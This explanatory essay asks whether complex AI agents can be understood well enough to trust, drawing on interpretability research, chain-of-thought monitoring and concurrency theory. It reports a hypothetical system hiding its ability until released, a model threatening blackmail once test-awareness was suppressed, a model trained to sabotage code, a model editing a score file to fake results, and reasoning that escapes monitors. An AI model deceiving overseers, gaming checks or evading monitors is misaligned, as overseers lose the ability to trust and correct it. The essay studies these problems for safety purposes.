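# Can complex AI agents be understood well enough to trust, and when must trust replace understanding?

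## What is the argument that trust must replace understanding?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal over many steps. To fix a bug in a program, for example, it might search the files, write a change, run the program, read the error message and try again. Engineers also combine agents into groups. An agent architecture consists of the parts of an agent or group and the ways those parts pass information and control to one another. Some architectures are hard to follow because they are concurrent, meaning that several processes run in overlapping time, so the order of their steps can vary between runs. Others are hard to follow because they are self-modifying. Such a system changes its own code, tools, memory or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), or builds its own successor, so the system that runs afterwards is no longer exactly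 the one its engineers made.

The public expects the builders of a bridge or an aircraft to be able to explain why it works. Researchers disagree about whether the builders of complex agents can meet that expectation, and about what should replace it if they cannot. On one view, some of these systems will inevitably exceed human understanding, so people should test them and then trust them, much as they trust one another. This view combines claims about human minds, software and trust, and a person can accept some of them and reject others.

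### A dispute from 2014

Part of the argument appears in the comments under *Goal retention discussion with Eliezer*, an online forum post of 4 September in which the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) published an email from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. They were discussing whether an AI system would keep its original goals as it came to understand the world and itself better. Yudkowsky held that most systems that did not destroy themselves would end up with stable goals, but only once they could precisely predict the results of their own modifications. He made no such claim for a young system, which might start out as a jumble of self-modifying rules of thumb. Even when a system in his account can predict the results of its modifications, that ability does not let its builders foresee where the process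 will stop.

In the comments, one reader wondered whether those people might raise a young system like a child, limiting its powers and rewarding or punishing it according to how well it seemed to grasp human values. The same reader objected that nobody could distinguish a system that was really learning from one that was already far more intelligent than its keepers and was hiding it until they released it. Someone answered that the system was not a black box, so people could look inside and see how it worked. The reply was that past a certain level of complexity, a person can look inside and still not understand what is there.

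Two commenters then argued over inspection, one sceptical of it and the other defending it. The sceptic argued that tools and techniques help, but that people eventually reach the limits of the human brain anyway. The sceptic's example was a system of a few million threads (sequences of instructions that a program can run at the same time), each running different code, out of step with the others, on many computers, and all interacting. If such a system had also built itself up through self-modification, the sceptic said, the chance of understanding it by reading pieces of its code would be "very low".

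The defender replied that nobody had to read the whole thing. People would check that the code respected "whatever properties the human cares about" with the help of theorem provers (programs that construct or check formal proofs), software that checks code statistically, and sandboxes (sealed environments in which a program can run without affecting anything outside). None of these tools would improve itself. The system would also have to hand over traces, step-by-step records of its computation, and auditors would check a sample it could not predict. The defender compared the result to a lie detector for the system's ultimate goals, and thought an accurate one would be enough to make an AI that people could contain.

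The sceptic replied by asking what a complete trace would even be for millions of threads running out of step with one another, and the defender did not answer. The sceptic also doubted that a person with an IQ of 60 could use the lie detector to learn much about something that a person with an IQ of 150 wanted to hide. This is a good objection, because a lie detector helps only with the questions that the examiner thinks to ask. But a commenter replied in one line, with equal force, that every alternative strategy also depends in the end on a human brain.

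To some extent, the sceptic and the defender were discussing different systems. The sceptic described one that nobody had designed for inspection and that had then rewritten itself. The defender described one whose builders had chosen, from the outset, a design that leaves records they can check, and claimed only that some designs allow this. Both can be right. The practical questions that separate them are whether builders will accept such designs when others perform better, and whether people can state precisely, in advance, the properties they care about. "The program never deletes a file outside this folder" is much easier to state precisely than "The program never misleads its user", and the phrase about whatever the human cares about passes over that difficulty quickly.

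### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the case for replacing understanding with trust runs as follows.

1. Human understanding has limits: a person can follow only so many interacting parts.
2. Tools do not remove those limits, because a person must still make sense of what the tools report.
3. Concurrency and self-modification push some AI systems past the limits.
4. People trust one another without understanding how other people's minds work.
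5. People should therefore test such systems and then trust them.

The claims about human limits, tools, and systems that outgrow them come from the sceptic's comments. Nobody in the thread pointed out that people trust one another without understanding one another, or concluded that they should treat AI systems the same way. If anything, the thread counts against that conclusion. The dispute about inspection began because a reader thought that good behaviour under supervision could not settle whether a system was safe, and inspection was the proposed remedy. Returning to testing would bring back the problem of the system that plays dumb. The one-line comment applies to testing too, since the person who designs the tests and judges the results has a brain no larger than the inspector's.

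The claim about human limits is the least controversial of the claims about understanding, but it supports the argument least. No single person understands an airliner, but a company of engineers more or less does, because they have divided the aircraft into parts that meet at a modest number of well-defined points. Each team can rely on the known behaviour of the other teams' parts without understanding how they work inside. So a limit on what one person can understand does not by itself put a system beyond an organisation. This division fails when millions of threads can all affect one another, because there is no short list of meeting points, or when a system rewrites itself, because it can move the points its engineers agreed on. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about concurrency and self-modification, which has to be examined separately for each system.

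One reader in the discussion suggested that people could not understand code that a computer wrote directly in binary, without a programming language. Others replied that software can turn binary back into instructions a person can read, though not in large quantities. One added that people need such software for anything nontrivial, and that it works much better than doing the job by hand but still not very well. The reader withdrew the example. Tools in general seem to raise the limit on what people can understand, sometimes by a lot, without removing it. That limit is enough for the sceptic to deny that people can understand the whole system, but it does not show that they cannot check it. A prover that confirms one property gives a very short answer, and the person reading it needs to understand that property and have grounds for relying on the prover, but does not need to understand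 the system's other million threads.

The argument also does not show that trust must replace understanding. Even if nobody can understand or check a system, people could decline to use it, use it only where a failure would do little harm, or build a less capable system that they can understand. Trust becomes necessary only once someone has decided to use the system for something that matters.

### What "understanding" covers

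The sceptic and the defender used one word for different achievements. A lift in a block of flats can serve to separate them.

Mechanistic understanding means knowing what each part of a system does and how the parts together produce its behaviour. The engineer who maintains a lift has it, and knows how the motor, counterweight, cables, brake and door switches bring the cabin to the right floor and hold it there. Predictive understanding is the ability to say what a system will do without knowing how it does it. A long-time tenant may have only this, and know that the lift will come within a minute, that it stops with a jolt on the third floor, and that the doors stick in damp weather. A simple certificate is a proof or record that lets a checker confirm one property without understanding the whole system. For example, a notice in the cabin may record an inspector's test of the emergency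 brake under a stated load. A visitor with neither kind of understanding can learn from the notice that the cabin should not fall, but not whether it will come when called.

Someone can have any one of these achievements without the others. The engineer, with all the drawings, may be worse than the tenant at guessing which morning the lift doors will stick. The tenant's knowledge covers only the conditions of the last twenty years and may be worthless in a fire. The notice's reliability depends on the inspector and on what the inspector chose to inspect. A formal proof can be a far stronger certificate than the notice because readers can check its reasoning, while visitors to the lift have to take the inspector's word.

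In these terms, the sceptic argued that no one can have mechanistic understanding of a vast concurrent system that has rewritten itself. The defender offered certificates. The proposal to test and then trust depends on predictive understanding, because testers who watch a system form expectations about what it will do next. Even a total loss of mechanistic understanding would not settle how much people can have of the other two kinds.

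### Two early statements

The idea that people might build machines whose workings they could not follow is older than today's AI systems. Turing (1950) suggested writing a program for a child's mind and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments, rather than trying to program an adult mind directly. He expected that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside, though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He thought this would hold most strongly in the later stages of education. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the user wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and gets one only with a struggle. He also thought that learned processes never give completely certain results, because if they did, they could not be unlearned.

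So Turing gave up mechanistic understanding and kept part of predictive understanding, though he hedged even that part. Elsewhere in the paper he gave a reason for the hedge. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. He was responding to the argument that human beings cannot be machines because no one has found the laws of their behaviour, and he replied that failing to find such laws by observation does not show that there are none. The example also shows a possible limit of testing, since an outsider could test such a program for years and still be unable to predict its next answer, even if its writer knew exactly how it worked. Turing offered a challenge rather than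 a proof, and a program that turns one long number into another is an extreme case. Most systems that people want to use treat similar inputs in similar ways, which is a large part of why people want them. Still, the example gives reason to doubt that enough testing will always make a system predictable.

Ten years later the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) added, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, that people may understand a machine too slowly for their criticism of its work to be useful. Wiener had named and popularised cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He conceded that, in principle, people may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build. But this might take years or generations, and the machine would have finished its task long before. He compared this to a driver who sees the danger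 and brakes only after the car has hit the wall.

Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. A simple program scored each possible move with fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement. A learning program periodically reviewed the record of past games, worked out which weights would have best fitted the games won, and played on with those. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such a program could clearly beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer knows every factor the program considers and the rule by which it revises the weights, but doesn't understand, during the game, why it favours one move over another.

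He also explained why the power to switch a machine off is not enough. Patients with locomotor ataxia have healthy muscles but cannot stand because they don't sense where their limbs are. An operator who has a working switch but doesn't know what the machine is doing is in a similar position. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Late information is enough to cause this failure, even if nothing in the factory runs faster than human thought.

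Wiener wanted human understanding to develop in step with the performance of such machines, and he did not conclude that people should trust them. Where people cannot intervene once a machine has started, he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. His remedy was to scrutinize that purpose before switching the machine on.

Four months later, in the same journal, the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who had written a checkers program that learned, took an opposing view. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he denied that a machine is a genie or has a will. He held that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules that the programmer laid down. This claim concerns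 where a machine's behaviour comes from, not whether its programmer can foresee it. A programmer can write every rule without being able to foresee what follows from them, and so can lose at checkers to their own program. Turing had already found it strange to say that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do, since most of the programs they could put into it would produce behaviour they could not make sense of.

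### What "trust" adds

The rest of the argument depends on the word "trust", which is as loose as "understanding". To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, whatever the reason for that expectation. To trust an agent is to rely on it and also count on its goodwill or commitment, so its failure can be a betrayal. A family that plans a picnic around a dry forecast relies on the weather and is disappointed if it rains, but a friend who promised to bring the food and did not bother has betrayed their trust.

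Most of what people depend on without understanding calls only for reliance. Passengers board jets although nobody can trace every eddy in the engine exhaust, and few people could explain their own immune systems. These cases show that it can be sensible to depend on something without understanding its mechanism, and that opaque things are not always dangerous. They are a poor guide to AI agents in one respect, because an agent may notice a test and behave differently while it lasts, whereas the weather does the same thing whether or not anyone is measuring it. Among the familiar things people depend on without understanding, only other people might also do this. People are therefore the closest comparison, but they are also the case in which good conduct under test counts for least. An employer who hires a stranger relies on references, a contract, the law and a shared human nature as well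 as on the interview, and theories of trust between people differ over which of these matter.

Wiener also compared machines to slaves. A slaveholder, he wrote, wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help and also subservient, but complete intelligence is incompatible with complete subservience. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated the less intelligent Romans who owned them, and he expected something similar as machines became more capable.

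The conclusion that people should test complex agents and then trust them can therefore mean two things. On the modest reading, people may rely on a system that has done well on many tasks to do more tasks of the same kind. On the ambitious reading, testing justifies treating the system as committed to its users' interests, so that they may leave it to act in situations that no tester thought of. Only the ambitious reading replaces understanding with trust in the full sense, and people would need that reading for agents that work for long periods without supervision. But the modest reading also fails in the case raised by the reader who worried in 2014 about a system that played dumb. If a system can tell a test from real use, no task in real use is quite the same kind of task as the ones in the test.

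## How much of a single agent can people understand?

An agent built on a language model has two parts, and people understand one much better than the other. The first is an ordinary program that passes the user's request to the model, runs the tools the model calls, returns the results and determines when to stop. Programmers wrote it and can explain what each piece is for. The second is the model, a very long list of weights that nobody chose individually. The model accounts for most of the agent's usefulness and most of the difficulty in understanding it.

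### Parts with few connections

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses two imaginary watchmakers to explain why complex things so often consist of parts within parts. Hora and Tempus both make fine watches of about 1,000 pieces. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart. Hora assembles stable groups of ten pieces, joins ten groups into a larger one, and makes a watch from ten of those, so when he is interrupted he loses only the group he is working on. Simon estimated that with a 1% chance of interruption each time a piece is added, Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

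Study questions from MIT credit the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with noticing that the calculation is wrong, though the answer is off by only a factor of two. If each piece carries a chance *p* of interruption, the number of pieces a watchmaker must add, on average, before *n* of them go in without a break is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

This gives about 2.3 million pieces for Tempus and about 1,170 for Hora's 111 groups, a ratio of roughly 2,000. Simon had counted five pieces for each of Hora's attempts at a group, but nine in ten attempts succeed and use all ten pieces.

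Simon's example of a heated building is more relevant to understanding systems than the parable, which is about constructing them. The building's outer walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room will reach roughly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days the temperature has evened out across the whole building. In the short run each room's temperatures change almost independently of the other rooms, and in the long run a room affects the others only through its average temperature. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. Someone studying the building can take one room at a time and, once a room's temperature has evened out, measure it with a single thermometer.

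Separable parts also make faults and solutions much easier to find. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who can only try whole combinations needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500, because the thief can solve one dial at a time. A programmer who can test one function of a program at a time has much the same advantage.

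Simon admitted that very few of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable, but thought they are common in nature because systems built from stable parts have time to form. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of the paper, found this "a little optimistic", since the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. Simon also allowed that any important complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape human understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than people are capable of.

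Trained models may lack a neat hierarchy of parts. Simon expected complex systems to be hierarchical because half-built things tend to fall apart unless they consist of stable pieces. Training adjusts a great many weights at once, and most adjustments make the network work a little better, so a half-trained network doesn't fall apart and doesn't need stable pieces. A network may still have neat parts, but Simon's main reason for expecting them doesn't apply.

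### Design and search

In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint argues that engineers shape each part so that a short description of it will be true. A programmer using a database can think of rows and tables without knowing which bits change in the computer's memory. Flint calls a description helpful if it is simple and accurate, where accurate means that people can treat the part as if it were as simple as described without being harmed or surprised. An abstraction layer is an object together with such a description. A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer built from parts that are themselves comprehensible, with only a limited amount of extra work joining them. This limit caps how much anyone has to keep in mind at each level.

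Flint contrasts design with search, in which engineers write down a measure of success and let a computer adjust candidates until one scores well. Training a neural network is a search of this kind. The measure rewards performance, so a tangled network that performs well scores as highly as a tidy one. Tangled networks far outnumber tidy ones, so the search usually finds a tangled one. Anyone can learn that a network for telling dogs from cats takes in a picture and gives out a label with a probability. But nobody has comparably helpful descriptions of its parts, so nobody understands it the way an engineer understands a lift.

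Flint's worked example gives search the best possible conditions. Someone who has never heard of a sorting algorithm has to sort lists of whole numbers, and people will die if a single answer is wrong. They could train a network. The training signal would be perfect, because they know exactly what a sorted list is. They can generate unlimited examples, and they know the full range of possible inputs. Even if the trained network passed every test, Flint would be very uncomfortable using it, because the tests contained a longest list and a largest number, and nothing guarantees that the network will behave the same way beyond them. To vouch for it, he would take it apart layer by layer, write fragments of ordinary code to describe what each piece seemed to do, and check whether the reassembled code was a correct sorting method. So even under these conditions, he would trust the network only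 after turning it into something like a designed program.

For sorting, a program of a few lines can check that each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input. A user could then run a network they don't trust and need only a plan for the occasional output that fails the check. Very few of the tasks that people give to agents have answers this easy to check.

Some models may not need taking apart. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University whose work Flint discusses, argues that most opaque models have a readable substitute that is about as accurate. Because any set of training data is finite, many different models will score almost as well as the best one, and some of them are likely to be simple. Her examples include short lists of rules that predict from someone's age, sex and number of past offences whether the police will arrest them again within two years.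 Flint agrees with much of this but thinks Rudin asks for too much simplicity. Few people could work out a 3D printer by looking at it, yet it is easy to use with a good manual, and he would like computers to produce complex models and accurate manuals together. He proposes this as a research programme, not a finished method. Rudin's rule lists, which make a yes-or-no prediction, are also far simpler than an agent that can repair software.

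### The size of a mind

In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) argued that a program for a whole human mind would be too large and too tangled for people to check. To estimate its size, he supposed an adult might have 100,000 words and concepts, as many general facts, as many goals, and about 600,000 patterns for seeing, hearing and moving. Memories of events add the most. A seventy-year life contains some 36 million minutes. If a person spends a third of them in dreamless sleep, learns one thing in each of the others and forgets nine-tenths of what they learn, more than two million memories remain. The total is about three million items, though Cherniak treated this as a rough guide and allowed for anything from one million to ten million.

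Cherniak compared the mind's program with the largest software project of his day, the planned control program for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile defense system. Estimates put that program at up to ten million lines. If a mind has ten million items and each takes a hundred statements to write down, its program is a hundred times longer. Cherniak also cited studies that found about one bug per hundred statements in software even after proper testing. At that rate the mind's program would have around ten million bugs, and attempts to fix them would introduce more, since corrections tend to be more error-prone than the original code. Mathematical proof would not help much. The computer scientist David Parnas had seen proofs of correctness only for programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof for a very large program would be too unwieldy for anyone to check with confidence.

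Cherniak thought the structure of a mind would make matters worse. Beliefs bear on one another, so an error in one can spread to many, whereas a bad spot on a disk damages only what is stored there. He called a program with this structure a failure amplifier. It would also rely on rules of thumb that are fast but sometimes wrong, because exact reasoning takes too long. To judge whether such a rule is reliable enough, a tester has to know which situations will come up and how much each one matters. That depends on human purposes, which nobody has written down in full.

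Cherniak's worry about size has held up less well than his worry about structure. Flint mentions in passing that engineers have built search engines of billions of lines in a few years. If that is even roughly right, ordinary software has already passed the length Cherniak assigned to the mind, and engineers still maintain it without removing every bug. Cherniak had noticed that people live with buggy software as long as they can be reasonably sure where the bad cases are. He also restricted his conclusion to programs with the unwieldy structure of a mind, and conceded that people might understand the mind's overall plan and any submodule that can be cleanly separated. Programmers divided search engines into modules on purpose, but nobody divided a language model that way, so his worry about structure applies to it.

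He notes in passing that the genetic instructions for building a brain have to fit into human DNA, which has room for perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 pages of text, far less than he estimated for the mind's program. Similarly, the code that trains today's language models is short enough for its authors to read, but the resulting models are too large to read.

Cherniak also asked whether people could rationally rely on a complete artificial mind as much as on a human taxi driver, and suspected that such a program might "rightfully" remain a laboratory curiosity. Companies now sell agents for serious work, so his suspicion was a poor forecast of what people would do, but they may still have been wrong to do it.

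### A chip that engineers fully understand

In practice, people who want to know how a trained model works have to study it from outside, by recording its activity and interfering with it, much as neuroscientists study a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried that approach on a device that was already well understood, the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors and record every one of them at every moment. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's three behaviours, and tested whether standard neuroscience methods would recover what an electrical engineering student knows about how the chip works.

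One method copies the study of brain injuries. Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The few hundred others were each necessary for only one or two games. These transistors carry out small general operations, such as parts of an addition, that some games needed while starting up and others did not. The removals accurately showed which transistors each game needed to start, but they could lead a careless reader to the wrong kind of explanation, that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors.

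The other methods did little better. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none directly controlled it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those of a real brain, but they were by-products. A technique that looks for influence between regions found some true connections but missed the obvious one from the accumulator, where the chip keeps running results, to the other registers. The most successful method compressed all the activity into six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real features of the chip, but they do not explain how it processes information.

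Jonas and Kording wanted neuroscientists to test their methods on known machines before trusting them on brains. Their experiment is also encouraging for people who study trained models. The methods missed the chip's simple, accurate textbook description, so when researchers fail to find such a description of a network, the failure may come from their tools. Jonas and Kording also thought they would have learned more from removing transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can do something close to that with a language model, because they can write any prompt, run it a thousand times and change any number inside the model as it runs.

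### What researchers can read in a language model

Interpretability research explains a trained model's behaviour from its internal computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an earlier study from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced several behaviours of Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way. According to *J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, these included multi-step reasoning that never appeared in the output, planning ahead in poetry, and circuits that worked across languages. Discussing a newer Anthropic study, the article's author remarks that readers may feel they have heard claims about reading a model's mind several times already. The newer study gives the most precise picture so far of how much researchers can and can't read.

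Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, a list of numbers called an activation carries what the model has computed so far. The researchers wanted to know which word, if any, an activation in the middle of the stack disposes the model to produce. To find out, they measured how a small change in the activation at layer ℓ and token *t* would alter the final activation at that token and at every later one, and averaged the answer over a thousand prompts:

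$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Each *h* is an activation, and the average *J* is a table of numbers, with one table per layer. Multiplying an activation by *J* and passing the result through the model's last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary, produces a ranked list of words. The researchers call this the Jacobian lens. Averaging matters because a calculation on a single prompt would mix up what the activation generally makes the model more likely to say with how the model is using it at that moment.

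The words often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers "8", and partway through its layers the lens shows "spider". To test whether the answer depends on this pattern, the researchers replaced it with the one for "ant", and the model answered "6". They also replaced "France" with "China" in four prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency, and all four answers changed to match. This is much better evidence than the missing transistors gave, because the researchers changed one thing, predicted a specific new answer and got it.

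The method can read only a small part of the model's activity, which the researchers call the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations at any layer and, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, holds only a few dozen concepts at a time. In roughly the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise, and the basic lens can name only concepts that have a single-token word. But the J-space can strongly affect the model's answers. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into its J-space part and the rest, then swapped one concept for another. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. When they deleted the whole J-space, the model still wrote fluently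 and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

The lens reads a small part of the model's activity that seems to do much of its deliberate reasoning. It is a first, partial version of the lie detector for an AI system's goals that the defender of inspection wanted in 2014. It also depends less on the examiner's questions, since it returns the highest-ranking words whether or not anyone was looking for them.

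### Explaining one behaviour, vouching for a model

Anthropic has used the lens to look for bad behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model never tried blackmail, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with noticing a test, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. In another experiment, colleagues had trained a model to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary requests, even when the code looked unremarkable, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of the model's replies. It showed no such words for an unmodified model.

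These are impressive results about particular behaviours, but in each case someone had staged the scenario or trained in the fault, and so knew roughly what evidence of the problem would look like. An auditor vouching for a new model has to do more than explain one behaviour. They must rule out faults anywhere in the model, under any prompt. To do that by examining its internals, they would need descriptions that cover the whole model.

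An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why a clean reading from the lens can't fill that gap. They asked the model to predict the next word of a passage that called for an adjective. It produced one, but the lens never returned "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When they asked instead what part of speech would come next, the word appeared at three positions. The model used the fact in both cases, but the lens showed it only in the second. In another experiment, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed the model's answer about which language a passage was in, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anything the model does by well-practised habit can bypass the part that people can read, so the lens might miss a bad habit that a model had learned thoroughly enough.

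Developers can also change what appears in a model's J-space. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, words such as "honest" appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. But if a company trained a model never to voice suspicious thoughts, the model might stop having them, or it might do the same reasoning where the lens can't detect it. Nobody yet has good grounds for saying which is more likely.

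### The written chain of thought

Most people who supervise agents have no access to their activations. They usually have the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers or acts. This is much easier to use, because anyone who can read can follow it, and it is often enough. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the model was asked to raise a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. It had written down its decision to make the edit, so a careful reader could have caught it from the text alone. The lens also showed the words "manipulation" and "realistic", which suggested that the model meant the false figures to look plausible.

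But models can also reason without writing anything down. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens detected "nine" and then "seven", but the copied sentence contained neither. A chain of thought can therefore show that a step took place, but a step's absence from it is weak evidence that the step didn't happen.

How weak depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. A workspace of a few dozen concepts is small, and people doing long division face a similar limit, since past a certain length they have to write down intermediate results. If agents are under the same pressure, the important steps in long tasks will tend to appear in the text, and supervisors can expect to learn more from the chain of thought on a day's work than on a single question. But when researchers asked models to hold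 something in mind while copying text, larger models generally did better, so the amount of unwritten reasoning may grow. A model may also add a written step after it has effectively settled on its answer. Researchers can check for this much as they checked "spider", by altering the written step and seeing whether the answer changes.

### When an AI writes the explanation

A person can read a few dozen words from a lens, but not for every token that a busy agent processes in a week, so the obvious step is to have another AI system read them and summarize what it finds. *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (The Machine Herald, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a method in May 2026 that turns a model's activations into plain English. The article's byline lists Claude Sonnet 4.6, so its readers are relying on one AI system's account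 of how another AI system describes a third.

This extends how much people can learn, perhaps greatly. But someone who accepts a written explanation because its author is usually right has learned something only as a patient learns from a doctor, without following the mechanism. Whether they have good reason to believe the explanation depends on the author. Flint, like Rudin, distrusts explanations produced after the fact to persuade people, since they may bear little relation to what a model does. A fluent system that has learned to write satisfying paragraphs could easily produce such explanations. The Jacobian lens is safer in this respect because a fixed calculation produces its lists, and anyone with the weights can repeat it.

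People can still have good reason to believe an AI-written explanation, because they can test it without trusting the AI that wrote it. If the explanation attributes an answer to a particular internal pattern, researchers can replace the pattern and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Testing a random sample of explanations will give a fair estimate of how often the explainer is wrong, provided its mistakes are spread across the cases it handles. If it is wrong mainly in rare cases, and those are the ones that matter, a sample will probably miss them. If the same company trained the explainer and the agent on similar data, they may also share blind spots.

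The old hope for proofs of correctness ran into a similar problem. Cherniak recalled that Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that elementary arithmetic is consistent, but had to use methods more powerful than arithmetic itself. Asked whether the proof had made him feel more secure about mathematics, the logician Alfred Tarski answered, "Yes, by an epsilon," meaning a very small amount. The proof added little because anyone who doubted arithmetic had at least as much reason to doubt the methods behind the proof. Likewise, an explainer adds little if it is as large and opaque as the agent it explains and people have no separate way to check its work. A smaller explainer with a narrower job can add much more if people test its claims by experiment.

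## What do many agents running at once add?

Even if people could follow every step a single agent takes, several agents running at once would still be hard to understand, because their steps can happen in a different order on every run, and the order can change the result. Programmers met this problem in ordinary software long before language-model agents existed, and they know a good deal about when it can be solved.

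### Counting the orders

Two cash machines each add £10 to the same account, which holds £100. Each machine reads the balance, then writes back a figure £10 higher. If one machine finishes before the other starts, the account ends up with £120. If both read before either writes, both write £110 and one deposit is lost. The two reads and two writes can happen in six orders, and four of them lose a deposit.

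Programmers call each possible order an interleaving. For *n* processes of *k* steps each, the number of interleavings is

$$\frac{(nk)!}{(k!)^n}$$

If *n* processes each take *k* steps, the steps can interleave in (*nk*)!/(*k*!)ⁿ ways. The numerator counts every ordering of all the steps, and dividing by *k*! for each process leaves only the orderings that keep its steps in their fixed sequence. Two processes of ten steps have 184,756 interleavings, three have about 5.6 trillion, and four have about 4.7 × 10²¹. A tester trying a million orders a second would need less than a fifth of a second for two processes, about two months for three, and roughly 150 million years for four.

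A test run follows one interleaving, and the tester usually can't choose which. Some are more likely than others, because a processor tends to let one process take many steps before it switches to another. The two safe orders at the cash machines might account for nearly every run, and a deposit might vanish once in several million. An engineer who investigates a customer's complaint by repeating the same two deposits will probably see the right balance. Adding a line of code to record what happens alters the timing and may hide the fault.

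The formula overstates the difficulty in one way, because most interleavings give the same result. If each of three ten-step processes touches shared data in only one step, only the order of those three steps matters, which leaves six orders to consider instead of 5.6 trillion. The number of orders a person has to think about therefore depends mostly on how much the processes share, which designers can partly control.

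### Four years without a fault

In *The Problem with Threads* (2006), the computer scientist Edward Lee describes a failure in Ptolemy II, a program his group at Berkeley worked on. In early 2000 the group wrote the code that stops any thread from seeing a half-finished change to the program's structure. Reviewers, including concurrency experts, checked the design and then the code. Automatic tests ran every line, and the group repeated them each night on a machine with two processors, where threads mix differently than they do on one. Many people then used Ptolemy II, and every use ran this code. On 26 April 2004 it deadlocked, with threads waiting for one another to release something and none able to continue.

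The tests had run every line of the code, but not in every order. Lee credited his group's careful procedures with catching many other concurrency faults, but they missed the deadlock, and he concluded that testing may never reveal all the problems in nontrivial code of this kind. In slides, Lee describes a review that found unsafe code in the same project after years of use without trouble. The team repaired it, and three days later a user in Germany reported a deadlock.

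A much smaller example shows how the trouble arises. An object in a program holds a value and a list of "listeners" that it notifies whenever the value changes. The obvious version, about twenty lines long, works with a single thread. With several, one thread can add a listener while another is working through the list, which will probably crash the program. The usual remedy is a lock, which lets in one thread at a time. But if a thread holds the lock while it notifies a listener, the listener may wait for a second lock held by a thread that is waiting for the first, so neither can continue. A careful programmer therefore copies the list under the lock and notifies the listeners after releasing it. Even then, two threads can set the value in one order and send their notifications in the other, leaving every listener with an out-of-date value, a problem Lee leaves as an exercise for the reader.

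He also gave a more general reason why threads are hard to understand. Two ordinary programs are equivalent if they finish from the same starting points with the same results, and an engineer can then replace one with the other without looking inside. But with threads, two pieces of code that behave identically on their own may behave differently when other threads are running, because another thread can act between any two of their steps. To know that a replacement is safe, the engineer has to know about every other thread that might be running. This undermines the division of labour that lets a company's engineers together understand an airliner.

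### Designs that make the order harmless

Lee pointed out that people survive in a physical world full of things happening at once because they reason about it quite well. He blamed the difficulty of concurrent programming on threads, which share everything by default and leave the programmer to rule out bad orderings of events one at a time. He wanted designers to start with parts whose combined result doesn't depend on timing, and to allow unpredictability only where they need it.

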